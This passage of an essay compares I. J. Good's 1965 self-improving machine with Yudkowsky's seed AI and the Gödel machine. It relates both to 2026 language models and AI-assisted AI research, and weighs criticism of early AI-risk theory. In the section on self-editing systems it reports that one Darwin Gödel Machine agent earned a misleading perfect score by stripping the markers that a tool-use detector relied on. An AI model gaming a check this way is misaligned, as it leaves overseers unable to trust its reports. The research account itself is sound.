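In the 2001 plan, the AI eventually writes its own machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. After that, Yudkowsky expected the remaining work to look "more like teaching and less like programming". People would bring the AI's skills up to their own level, or it would get more computing power, or both.

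### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a formal version of a self-rewriting program. His chapter on it appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which also included Yudkowsky's paper. At least one version of LessWrong's article treats the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification for a seed AI.

A Gödel machine starts with a program for dealing with its surroundings and another that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, statements that it takes as given. They describe its hardware, its own software, what its designer knows about the environment, and the utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. It searches for a new program together with a proof that

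expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

When it finds one, it switches to the new program. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns one point an hour. Installing a rewrite would take five hours, during which the machine would earn nothing, but it would then earn 1.3 points an hour. Its total would be 95 × 1.3 = 123.5 points, compared with 100 without the rewrite. But ten more hours of searching might turn up a rewrite that also takes five hours to install and lets the machine earn two points an hour. Waiting would then yield 10 + 85 × 2 = 180 points. The machine can't make the first rewrite unless it can prove that switching now is better than waiting for something like the second.

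This is a very demanding condition. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, and finding proofs for others could take impossibly long. The proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms. If a rewrite makes the processor overheat and the axioms don't cover heat, the machine could prove that the rewrite is useful, make it, and then break down.

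The Gödel machine resembles the popular picture of a small program that rewrites itself more than Yudkowsky's design does, because it can start with a blind search and no general intelligence. It is also further than his design from Good's machine, whose synapses change by chance, with no check on whether any particular change helps. Some self-modifying systems built since 2025 fall between the Gödel machine and Good's, because they test whether a change helps instead of proving it.

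### What did these authors credit to Good?

Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treated the seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine, not on Good's design. In his account, Turing's machine has a fairly fixed structure and fills it with knowledge, whereas a seed AI also improves the structure. By that distinction, Good's first machine is much more like Turing's. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom quoted Good's famous paragraph as perhaps the first statement of the explosion scenario.

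Yudkowsky's 2002 draft, one of the main accounts of the seed AI, has several pages of references but doesn't cite Good, even for the argument in his 1965 essay. It cites later writers, including Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, on what might follow human-level AI.

That had changed by the time Yudkowsky (2006) drafted his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that an AI might become smarter extremely fast, gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason, and cited Good's 1965 essay for it. He then described an AI that rewrites its own cognitive functions. The citation supports the feedback argument, but a reader could easily assume that the idea of self-rewriting also came from Good.

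In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky was more careful to leave the machine's design open. He credited Good with the thesis that an advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could in turn build a smarter one. He asked how much extra intelligence would come from investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Only better algorithms have to involve rewriting a program.

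Shorter summaries often lose the distinction between a machine that improves itself and one that designs other machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says in its abstract that Good proposed that machines would one day "be smart enough to make themselves smarter". This isn't exactly wrong, but it replaces his main idea, that machines would design other machines, with his fallback. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes the process as a single machine repeatedly improving its own intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that an explosion in his sense requires merely that "a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans".

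By this point the machine has become a program, and its successor has become a later version of the same program. Neither change affects the feedback argument much, but together they make Good's chain of machines resemble a seed AI.

These authors credited Good with the term "intelligence explosion" and the feedback argument, but not with designing a program that rewrites itself. The abstract by Yudkowsky and colleagues comes closest to crediting him with more. The mistaken impression that he imagined a seed AI seems to come from paraphrase and from citations placed next to descriptions of someone else's design.

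### The two designs compared

The seed AI in this table is the one Yudkowsky described in 2001 and 2002.

| | Good's machine | Seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial size | Perhaps billions of artificial neurons | A complete but primitive mind; no figure for the length of the program |
| Cost | Perhaps $100 billion for a whole brain's neurons | No price; many programmers, and later more computers |
| What changes | Strengths of connections, then equipment and whole successors | Code, algorithms and concepts, then hardware too |
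| Who makes the first improvements | Designers and a teacher | Programmers, with a little help from the AI |
| Source of knowledge | Experience, reward and instruction | Concepts written by hand, then concepts the AI forms, then instruction |
| Role of a teacher | Central from early on | Mostly after the programmers have built a general intelligence |
| How readable it is to itself | Hardly at all; people have to teach it its own construction | Readable by design, perhaps with a special sense for code |
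| Insight or scale | Mostly scale, with some design | Mostly insight, with some help from scale |

Good and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply in the last row. Good was willing to accept a larger machine in place of a more ingenious design, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could meet the challenge just by making designs larger or more complicated, and that complexity for its own sake was "worse than useless". Early enthusiasts for neural networks claimed to use the same parallel architecture as the human brain. Yudkowsky replied that they should have claimed an earthworm's brain at most, and that even this would have been wrong.

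Yudkowsky did not share Good's hope of copying the brain without understanding it. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and wanted programmers to work out what each part of the mind was for before they replaced it with something simpler.

The row on what changes needs explaining, because Good's machine also modifies itself whenever it learns. In a 2002 email exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished a kind of self-modification, like the brain's, in which the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed while things at a higher level change. Good's network fits this description. Its connections change all the time but the designer's rule for changing them stays fixed, whereas a seed AI could rewrite that rule.

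The designs are closer on hardware than the table suggests. Yudkowsky listed the ability to absorb new hardware among an AI's advantages over people. He thought a project with an important result might attract enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power, much as Good had hoped early successes would bring in large grants. Yudkowsky estimated that the prefrontal part of the brain grew about sixfold in the five million years leading up to modern humans. Computing power doubled every 18 months, so it would grow sixfold in 3.9 years.

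Both men also expected machines to cooperate better than people do. In Yudkowsky's version, AIs share memories and skills directly instead of describing them in words.

### Does the explosion depend on the design?

Yudkowsky divided self-improving processes into weak and strong. Human culture is a weak one, because new knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge but the human brain stays much the same. In a strong process, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky gave the seed AI as his example, but Good's chain of machines seems to qualify too, since each new machine is a better designer than the last. Good's chain differs from a seed AI in that each improved machine has to be manufactured.

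To see how much this matters, suppose that each version of a machine is 20% better at design than the one before, and does the same design work 20% faster. The first redesign takes 100 hours of thought. After ten redesigns the machine is 6.2 times as good as it was at the start, and the thinking has taken 503 hours in total, or about 21 days. The rest of the time goes on turning each design into a working machine:

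| What each redesign involves | Delay each time | Total for ten redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| Editing, copying and testing a program | 10 hours | 25 days |
| Training a new simulated network | 2 months | 21 months |
| Building a new machine and copying in the old connection strengths | 1 year | 10 years |
| Building a new machine and teaching it from the beginning | 3 years | 30 years |

All four end up with the same ability, but the last takes more than 400 times as long as the first. Faster thinking would hardly help the last one, since thought accounts for only three weeks of its 30 years. It could speed up only by finding quicker ways to build and teach.

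The second row shows that a neural network isn't slow in itself. If it runs as a program on existing computers, nobody has to wait for a factory, and only the training takes time. Speed depends on how long it takes to produce a working successor, whether that successor is a network or another kind of program.

Hardware could also improve explosively if design were the only delay. Ray Solomonoff, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so any number of doublings would take less than four years. But if each new computer also takes a year to manufacture, no doubling can take less than a year.

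A program that edits itself may run out of code worth improving. In the example above, if the gains stopped after five redesigns, the program would be 2.5 times as good after about 17 days. It would then need new hardware, and progress would slow to the pace of the factory. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* argues that an AI could improve at around 30 different levels, from its hardware to its main algorithm. The gains at each level would shrink, but gains from different levels might multiply. A 20% gain at each of 30 levels would multiply ability by 237.

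A seed AI would also be easier to copy than Good's machine. Once it works, its owners can run it on every suitable computer they have, so one good AI researcher could become a thousand in a day. A second copy of Good's machine would need another few billion artificial neurons, which at ten dollars each would cost tens of billions of dollars unless mass production lowered the price.

So the design has a large effect on how fast an explosion would be, but much less on whether one would happen, which depends on whether each improvement leads to enough further improvement. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, as Milner had done for nerve cells. If each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 more on average, the first leads to a total of about 1,700 and then the process stops. If each triggers 1.0006 more, the process can go on indefinitely. Quick editing gets a program through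 its 1,700 improvements sooner, but it doesn't by itself raise the average above 1.

Several objections apply to both designs. J. S. Hall pointed out that if people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can presumably build another one like it, but it doesn't follow that either could improve itself without limit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analysed limits on computation that would restrict self-improving software. Those limits would also apply to a brain-like machine, since it has to compute too. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2002 that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that point. More than a decade later he was still quoting the researcher Anders Sandberg's complaint about a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

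Good's claim that people would never need to invent anything else also holds for either design, since it doesn't depend on an explosion. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* similarly argues that an AI might reach at least a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. The more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from AI that can take over the work of human researchers, and argues that this would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Either kind of machine could take over that work, though one that takes three years to build and teach would presumably do so later and in smaller numbers.

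Speed matters most for control. Someone building Good's machines one at a time would have years to examine each before asking it for a successor, while someone running the edited program might have ten hours. Yudkowsky therefore wanted people to solve the problem of control in advance, whereas Good had been prepared to ask the machine. Yudkowsky used the term "hard takeoff" for self-improvement that no longer needs significant human help and doesn't stop until it is well past the human level. He wrote in the 2001 plan that the AI's makers should have finished making it friendly to people by the time a hard takeoff began.

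## Which of the two designs do the AI systems of 2026 resemble?

The leading AI systems of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude, are large language models, which are artificial neural networks that companies train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. They get their abilities much as Good expected, by learning rather than from rules in their code. But they also write much of the code that goes into their successors, which is closer to what a seed AI was supposed to do.

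Good deserves less credit for a match if he could easily have been right by luck. His essay provides a suitable measure, in which a statement with prior probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. He once thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. On those odds, learning that neural networks prevailed provides one bit. If he had also picked the right learning rule from 32 equally plausible ones, that would have added five bits. The number 32 is invented, but the example shows why correctly predicting a mechanism deserves more credit than correctly predicting a general approach.

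| Feature | Good's machine | Leading systems of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Very large neural network | Very large neural network | Match, but a broad one |
| Hardware | Ultraparallel, perhaps with radio links | Thousands of parallel digital chips with wired and optical links | Match on parallelism, miss on radio |
| Cost | Very high | Very high | Match, but a broad one |
| Language | Great skill with ordinary language | The same | Match |
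| Meaning | Learned by the network | Learned by the network | Match |
| Attached equipment | A computer and a retrieval system | Programs to run and documents to search | Close match |
| Learning rule | Connections change by chance, with use | Gradient descent | Miss |
| Reinforcement | From a teacher | From people and automatic tests, late in training | Partial match |
| Control of activity | One assembly at a time, with a central regulator | Neither | Miss |
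| Upbringing | Like a child's, with senses and limbs | Mostly text | Miss |

### Size, hardware and cost

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion. A parameter is usually the weight of a single connection, so these figures are not directly comparable with the billion or ten trillion components in Good's two hypothetical machines. In Good's radio scheme, a parameter would be the tuning of one of a component's many filters, so it corresponds to a synapse.

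GPT-3 has about 4.7 million units in its feed-forward layers, the parts most like Good's neurons. That is about a thousandth of the number of neurons in the cortex Good described. Each unit has 12,288 incoming weights and as many outgoing ones, so like his neurons it has thousands of connections. If each neuron in the cortex has 2,000 synapses, Kimi K2 has a tenth as many parameters as the cortex has synapses. Even this comparison is loose, because a transformer (the type of network both models use) applies the same weights again at every word.

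Good contrasted fast, mostly serial computers with slow, parallel brains. Modern data centres are both fast and parallel. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has 16,896 arithmetic cores running at more than a billion cycles a second, so Colossus had about 1.7 billion cores, far more than the "millions of units" in Good's guess. Data centres have kept growing, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

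They also cite a report that American developers had cancelled $85 billion of data-centre projects in three years. The value of the cancelled projects alone is close to the $100 billion that Good thought a whole brain's neurons might cost, though a dollar in 1965 bought about ten times as much.

Good's claim that money can stand in for ingenuity can now be partly measured. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A developer with 2019 methods could make up for those seven years of other people's ingenuity by buying 700 times as much computing. At the common estimate of a threefold improvement each year, algorithmic efficiency would take a little over eight years to improve by Good's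 factor of 10,000.

Ingenuity can replace size only up to a point, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many of the better methods help most in very large training runs, so the two partly depend on each other. The experimentation that Good feared might be prohibitive has turned out to be feasible, but it takes a great deal of computing. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

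### Language and tools

Good expected his machine to translate languages and perhaps "generate fine prose and poetry at high speed". He also thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends on ordinary language rather than anything like formal logic. This was a fairly specific guess at a time when many AI programs were proving theorems in logic. Language models translate and write quickly, and they usually reason in ordinary words when they work on a research problem. They also learn meaning from examples, as word-vector models did before them, without anyone first having to design Good's canonical language.

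The AI systems of 2026 most closely match Good's design in the ordinary computer and the slower information store that he wanted to attach to his network. A language model working as an agent (a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task) has much the same equipment. To total 10,000 invoices, it can write a short program, run it and read the answer. It can also search documents for facts that its weights don't reliably hold.

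### How the training differs

Suppose a model has to continue "the cat sat on the", and the next word is "mat". If the model gives "mat" a probability of 10%, its error, or loss, is −log₂ 0.1, about 3.3 bits. Good measured information with the same formula, though he never proposed that a network should minimise it. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "mat" later gets 20%, the loss has fallen to 2.3 bits. This method is called gradient descent, and large models are trained with it on trillions of words.

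Good's rule can strengthen a synapse whether or not the network's answer was right, whereas gradient descent corrects each weight individually based on the error in the final answer. Good had no comparable way to work out which of a trillion connections caused a mistake.

His network would also keep learning as long as it was in use. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model retains what it learns in a conversation only while that text is still in its input. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a future AI system might discover networks that update their weights during use.

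Today's use of reinforcement partly matches what Good described. After training a model on text, developers usually show it examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic test. This resembles the training Good proposed in 1962, though he didn't expect anything like the enormous amount of text training that now comes first.

Nothing in these models corresponds to Good's assemblies and their fading traces. A transformer has direct access to earlier words, so in reciting pi it could use the last six digits themselves, including any repeats. Kimi K2 has a component that selects which parts of the network to use, about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each word or piece of a word. By coincidence, that's about one thirtieth, Good's guess for the share of the cortex in an assembly. But the component selects parts to save computing, and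 the activity doesn't circulate in them.

Good also got the order of events wrong. He expected machines to reach an ape's intelligence before they could converse, but language models hold conversations and write software without first mastering an ape's physical skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that capable robots might follow once AI can design its own successors.

### How much of a seed AI is there?

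Yudkowsky's seed AI starts as a mind whose parts its programmers understand. The designers of language models understand the training procedure but not most of what the weights represent, and a model can't read its own weights the way it reads a program.

Yudkowsky's predictions about the role of AI in programming were more accurate. He expected a stage at which people would supply nearly all the creativity, and an Anthropic employee describes something close to it, in which people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might overtake people at programming first, which is partly true of current systems. This is probably because there is a great deal of code to learn from and a computer can check much of the result, rather than because the systems have a special sense for code.

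Claude Code, Anthropic's program for using Claude to write software, looks like a seed AI in that it helps write its own code. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that Claude Code had written about 90% of that code. But the code is the software around the model, and editing it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Systems that edit their own code

Researchers have built several systems intended to modify themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with an agent that uses a fixed language model to solve programming tasks. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own code to produce a new agent. It then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it works. This test replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. Keeping older agents helps because two changes may turn a mediocre agent into a very good one.

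On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The system changed the agent's tools and working methods, for example by having it produce several solutions and choose among them. The language model stayed the same, and so did the procedures for keeping the archive and choosing parents. The system was therefore improving a program wrapped around a trained network. When the researchers tried to stop agents from reporting tool use that hadn't happened, one agent got a misleading perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

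Later projects made more of the process editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that can also change the procedure they use to modify themselves, which Good would have called a higher type of learning. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine evaluates whole lineages of agents to guide its search. An agent that scores 35% but has descendants scoring 50% may be a better parent than one that scores 40% and has descendants scoring 41%.

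Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs that people give it. A language model proposes changes, a human-written scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's language model, Gemini, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it helped improve the training of the model it depends on, completing a loop. However, Google DeepMind called such gains moderate and said that each round took months.

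Other systems work on how models are trained. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had language models propose training methods in 2024, and one of them wrote a new method for training models on people's preferences. A system called A-Evolve-Training ran four cycles of experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters and slightly improved its test results, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) alternates between an inner loop that improves the software around a fixed model and an outer loop that trains the model to work with that software.

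Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told reporters that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades, and that running research autonomously is far harder. The published gains fit his view. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the largest gain, but it began from a low starting point and improved by making better use of a model that people had already trained.

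### How much does AI help to build its successors?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which reports on its own staff and products. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

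Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, it has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, compared with 23% for two researchers in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

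The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

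In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this level covered 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. The figure is self-reported. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records and had Claude models rate Claude's role in them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

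When coding gets faster, research as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 56 hours, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the speed. Anthropic has found that its engineers' reviews of new code have become a bottleneck, and it hasn't found a sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress.

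### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. They quote Good's sentence about the intelligence explosion as an example of the assumption that machines able to design better machines must cause such an explosion. They answer that an explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find or some other input runs short. They credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and describe his idea as an extension of Good's argument.

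They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, the feedback sustains an acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, the percentage by which algorithms improve for each extra 1% of research effort, is estimated at about 1. The 6.5 comes from how scores have risen with computing. The gain per point, which is how much a model one point better raises research effort, therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A 15% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to add one more point.

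To estimate the real gain, they spread the reported fourfold increase in output over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, one point of progress leads to only about 0.6 of a point more, so progress would gradually slow with fixed staff and computers. To reach the threshold, output would have had to increase more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

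This is a rough calculation from self-reported data. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent gain per point may be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. This loop could add to the acceleration, though more slowly.

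*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) independently arrives at a similar threshold, and adds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of having crossed it. A company could double its rate of progress just by spending more on staff and computers. Feedback also takes time to act, so if each new model takes months to build and put to work, the loop could pass the threshold well before anyone can see it in the rate of progress.

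## What does Good's design show about early AI-risk theory?

Many of the best-known arguments about the dangers of superhuman AI were made before deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, came to dominate AI in the 2010s. Critics have since asked whether the people who made those arguments had the wrong kind of machine in mind. Good's essay is relevant because he argued for an intelligence explosion and expected a huge neural network to set it off.

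The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky because his forecasts about technology had a mixed record at best. Three of his criticisms bear on Good:

- Yudkowsky's technical work of the early 2000s doesn't seem to have had machine learning in mind, and his later forecasts reflected an AI field that was closer to traditional programming.
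- He expected an AI to improve because people, and later the AI itself, rewrote its code. Training hardly came into it.
- He expected a small team with a key insight and very little computing power to build an AI that would take over the world shortly afterwards.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked out bad predictions and hadn't properly read the technical papers, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. After the discussion, he wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it better.

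These are criticisms of one author, but it's easy to stretch them to cover all early AI-risk theory, or everyone who has argued for an intelligence explosion. Good's essay can be used to test only these broader claims.

### Did anyone expect neural networks?

Good expected the machine to use neural networks, and he said so within a few pages of his famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion. The claim that nobody who argued for an intelligence explosion expected neural networks is therefore false. But his 1965 essay is not evidence of what people thought after 2000, and that evidence has to come from their own writing.

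Yudkowsky's writing suggests that he knew the case for neural networks and wasn't convinced by it. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered a correspondent who expected memory, analogy and imagination to emerge from artificial neural networks. He contrasted classical AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by rules, with connectionism, which he described as the idea that "you cannot explicitly program intelligence".

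In a post of 17 November 2008 he argued that logical and connectionist AI are only two of many possible designs, according to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*. He objected mainly to the way people marketed neural networks. He argued that the failure of logical programs to produce general intelligence was no reason to expect networks to succeed, and that networks had also been failing for 30 years. This argument doesn't rule out that he privately expected networks to win, but in a comment below the post he wrote that he was "no fan of neurons".

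His chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* is better evidence for the defence. He complained that users can't tell how a neural network reaches its decisions, and he described a "nightmare scenario" in which the powerful techniques available to everyone could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one. He evidently took seriously the possibility that opaque methods would produce AI, even though he didn't want to use them.

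Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion online in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints both exchanges. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky called the human brain "a completely crap design" because people reliably fail some simple logic problems, and he said he hoped to build something quite unlike it. But rejecting the brain as a model doesn't rule out neural networks, since today's networks copy very little of it.

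MIRI's own staff have conceded part of the criticism. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) say it is fair to call MIRI slow to realise how far deep learning might go. They argue that in 2003 deep learning didn't work and nothing else worked very well either, so it was reasonable to guess that progress would require a better understanding of intelligence. They credit Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with better predictions. It therefore looks too strong to say that nobody expected neural networks to succeed, even for the years after 2000.

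Soares recalls that in January 2015 he gave deep learning a 10–40% chance of leading all the way to general AI. If it does, the formula that measures a language model's error gives a loss of 3.3 bits for a 10% forecast and 1.3 bits for a 40% forecast. Good's loss would be less than one bit, assuming that by "most likely" he meant better than even odds.

I think it is a bit unfair to criticize later authors who cited Good's essay for neglecting a possibility it raised alongside the intelligence explosion. By 2003, Good's confidence was weak evidence, because he had expected a really useful artificial brain by about 1988 and neural networks had still achieved little.

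### Does the argument need a readable program?

The early plans involved a lot of programming. Garfinkel recounts that in 2001 the Singularity Institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for building a seed AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

Soares and Bensinger deny that this meant writing everything by hand. They think Yudkowsky's best guess was an AI that would look small, clean and well understood compared with the products of deep learning. Its designers would understand intelligence well enough to avoid leaving the whole job to something like gradient descent, but the AI could still learn much on its own. This fits the 2001 plan, in which programmers write a concept by hand, then delete it to see whether the AI can form it. It is therefore fair to call the AI Yudkowsky had in mind "readable", but only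 partly fair to call it "hand-written".

Their main reply is that the argument from recursive self-improvement was meant to counter views common around 2008. They say most people who discussed the subject then thought that human-level AI was impossible, that it couldn't get far beyond human ability, or that economic growth would continue much as before. The argument was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave people far behind, whether or not it began as a seed AI.

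Good used the intelligence explosion in much the same way, to answer someone who thought machine intelligence would stop at the human level. After mentioning Bowden's view that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, Good commented that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'".

A reader of Soares and Bensinger's post objected that it distorts the history, because the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI. The reader has a point, but the two accounts are compatible, because an organisation can have both a general argument about advanced AI and a particular plan for building one. Soares and Bensinger also say that a seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses.

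Good's design shows that the general argument doesn't depend on the machine having a readable program. His first machine can't read its own network, but it can still design a successor if it's good enough at engineering, just as people can design things without reading their own brains.

The criticism is stronger against the early plans for safety than against the argument that there is a problem. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would preserve exactly the same goal through repeated rounds of self-improvement. It's hard even to say what this would mean for a neural network whose goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of connection strengths.

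People still disagree about whether this makes the danger larger or smaller. A system's goals are hard to check if nobody can read them. But some critics argue that networks trained on human writing also absorb human values and ways of thinking, which a seed AI might not have done. Good's essay can't settle this, because he never explained how teaching would make his machine docile.

The argument's age also limits what it can prove. It dates from 1965, so it can't rest on knowledge of how today's networks behave. The announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book warned that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". That claim needs evidence about current techniques, which Good's paragraph doesn't provide.

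### A small team in a basement

Yudkowsky's own words support the criticism about small teams. In 2005, in a passage that Garfinkel quotes, he wrote that his theory of AI might let the project get by with fewer people, but "those few people will have to be brilliant". In the 2011 debate he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a team combines some deep new insights with published ones, works in its basement for a while, and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He thought AI needed good methods and well-chosen people with freedom to explore, and he rejected the approach he called "throw warm computers at the problem".

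Hanson thought a few insights were rarely enough. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights that a large community accumulates.

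Hanson applied this to AI too, arguing that Lenat's self-modifying program Eurisko stopped improving because it contained too little knowledge. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a large collection of knowledge for a computer to reason with. Yudkowsky replied that after fifteen years Cyc didn't seem to work even as well as Eurisko.

Garfinkel points out that the evidence since then favours Hanson on the importance of computing power and content, though he faults Hanson for praising Cyc, which now looks like a dead end. Knowledge turned out to be essential, but neural networks get it by training on huge amounts of text.

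Yudkowsky expected a small project to be enough, partly because the human genome contains so little information. Garfinkel found it plausible that about ten million lines of code could be enough to train a system with all of a person's abilities, but he thought computing power could still be the main bottleneck. The same short training program might produce a poor system on one computer and an excellent one on ten thousand.

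Soares and Bensinger also count the debate as a success for Yudkowsky on a different question. Hanson had doubted that a superintelligence could outstrip the rest of humanity, and then DeepMind's AlphaZero far surpassed human play in board games. Soares and Bensinger quote Yudkowsky's remark that reality turned out more extreme than his own position. AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can quickly surpass what people have learned over centuries, at least in a narrow field. But it didn't rewrite its own code, and a company with enormous computing resources built it, so it gives little support to the basement scenario.

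Good's expectations were very different from Yudkowsky's. He thought the artificial neurons for a whole brain might cost $100 billion, and in 1962 he imagined America and Russia each building a machine. Someone can therefore argue for an intelligence explosion without expecting a cheap project or a single winner. Hanson said in 2011 that the main disagreement was over how local the rapid change would be at first, and Good's feedback argument doesn't cover that.

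Good expected the change to be sudden once a machine reached the critical size. Yudkowsky similarly wrote of "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point", followed by very fast growth. An expensive project could also lead to a sudden intelligence explosion, so the failure of the basement scenario doesn't rule one out.

### Moravec's case for raw power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a fuller early case for the importance of computing power than Good did. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that AI had made disappointing progress partly because computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems.

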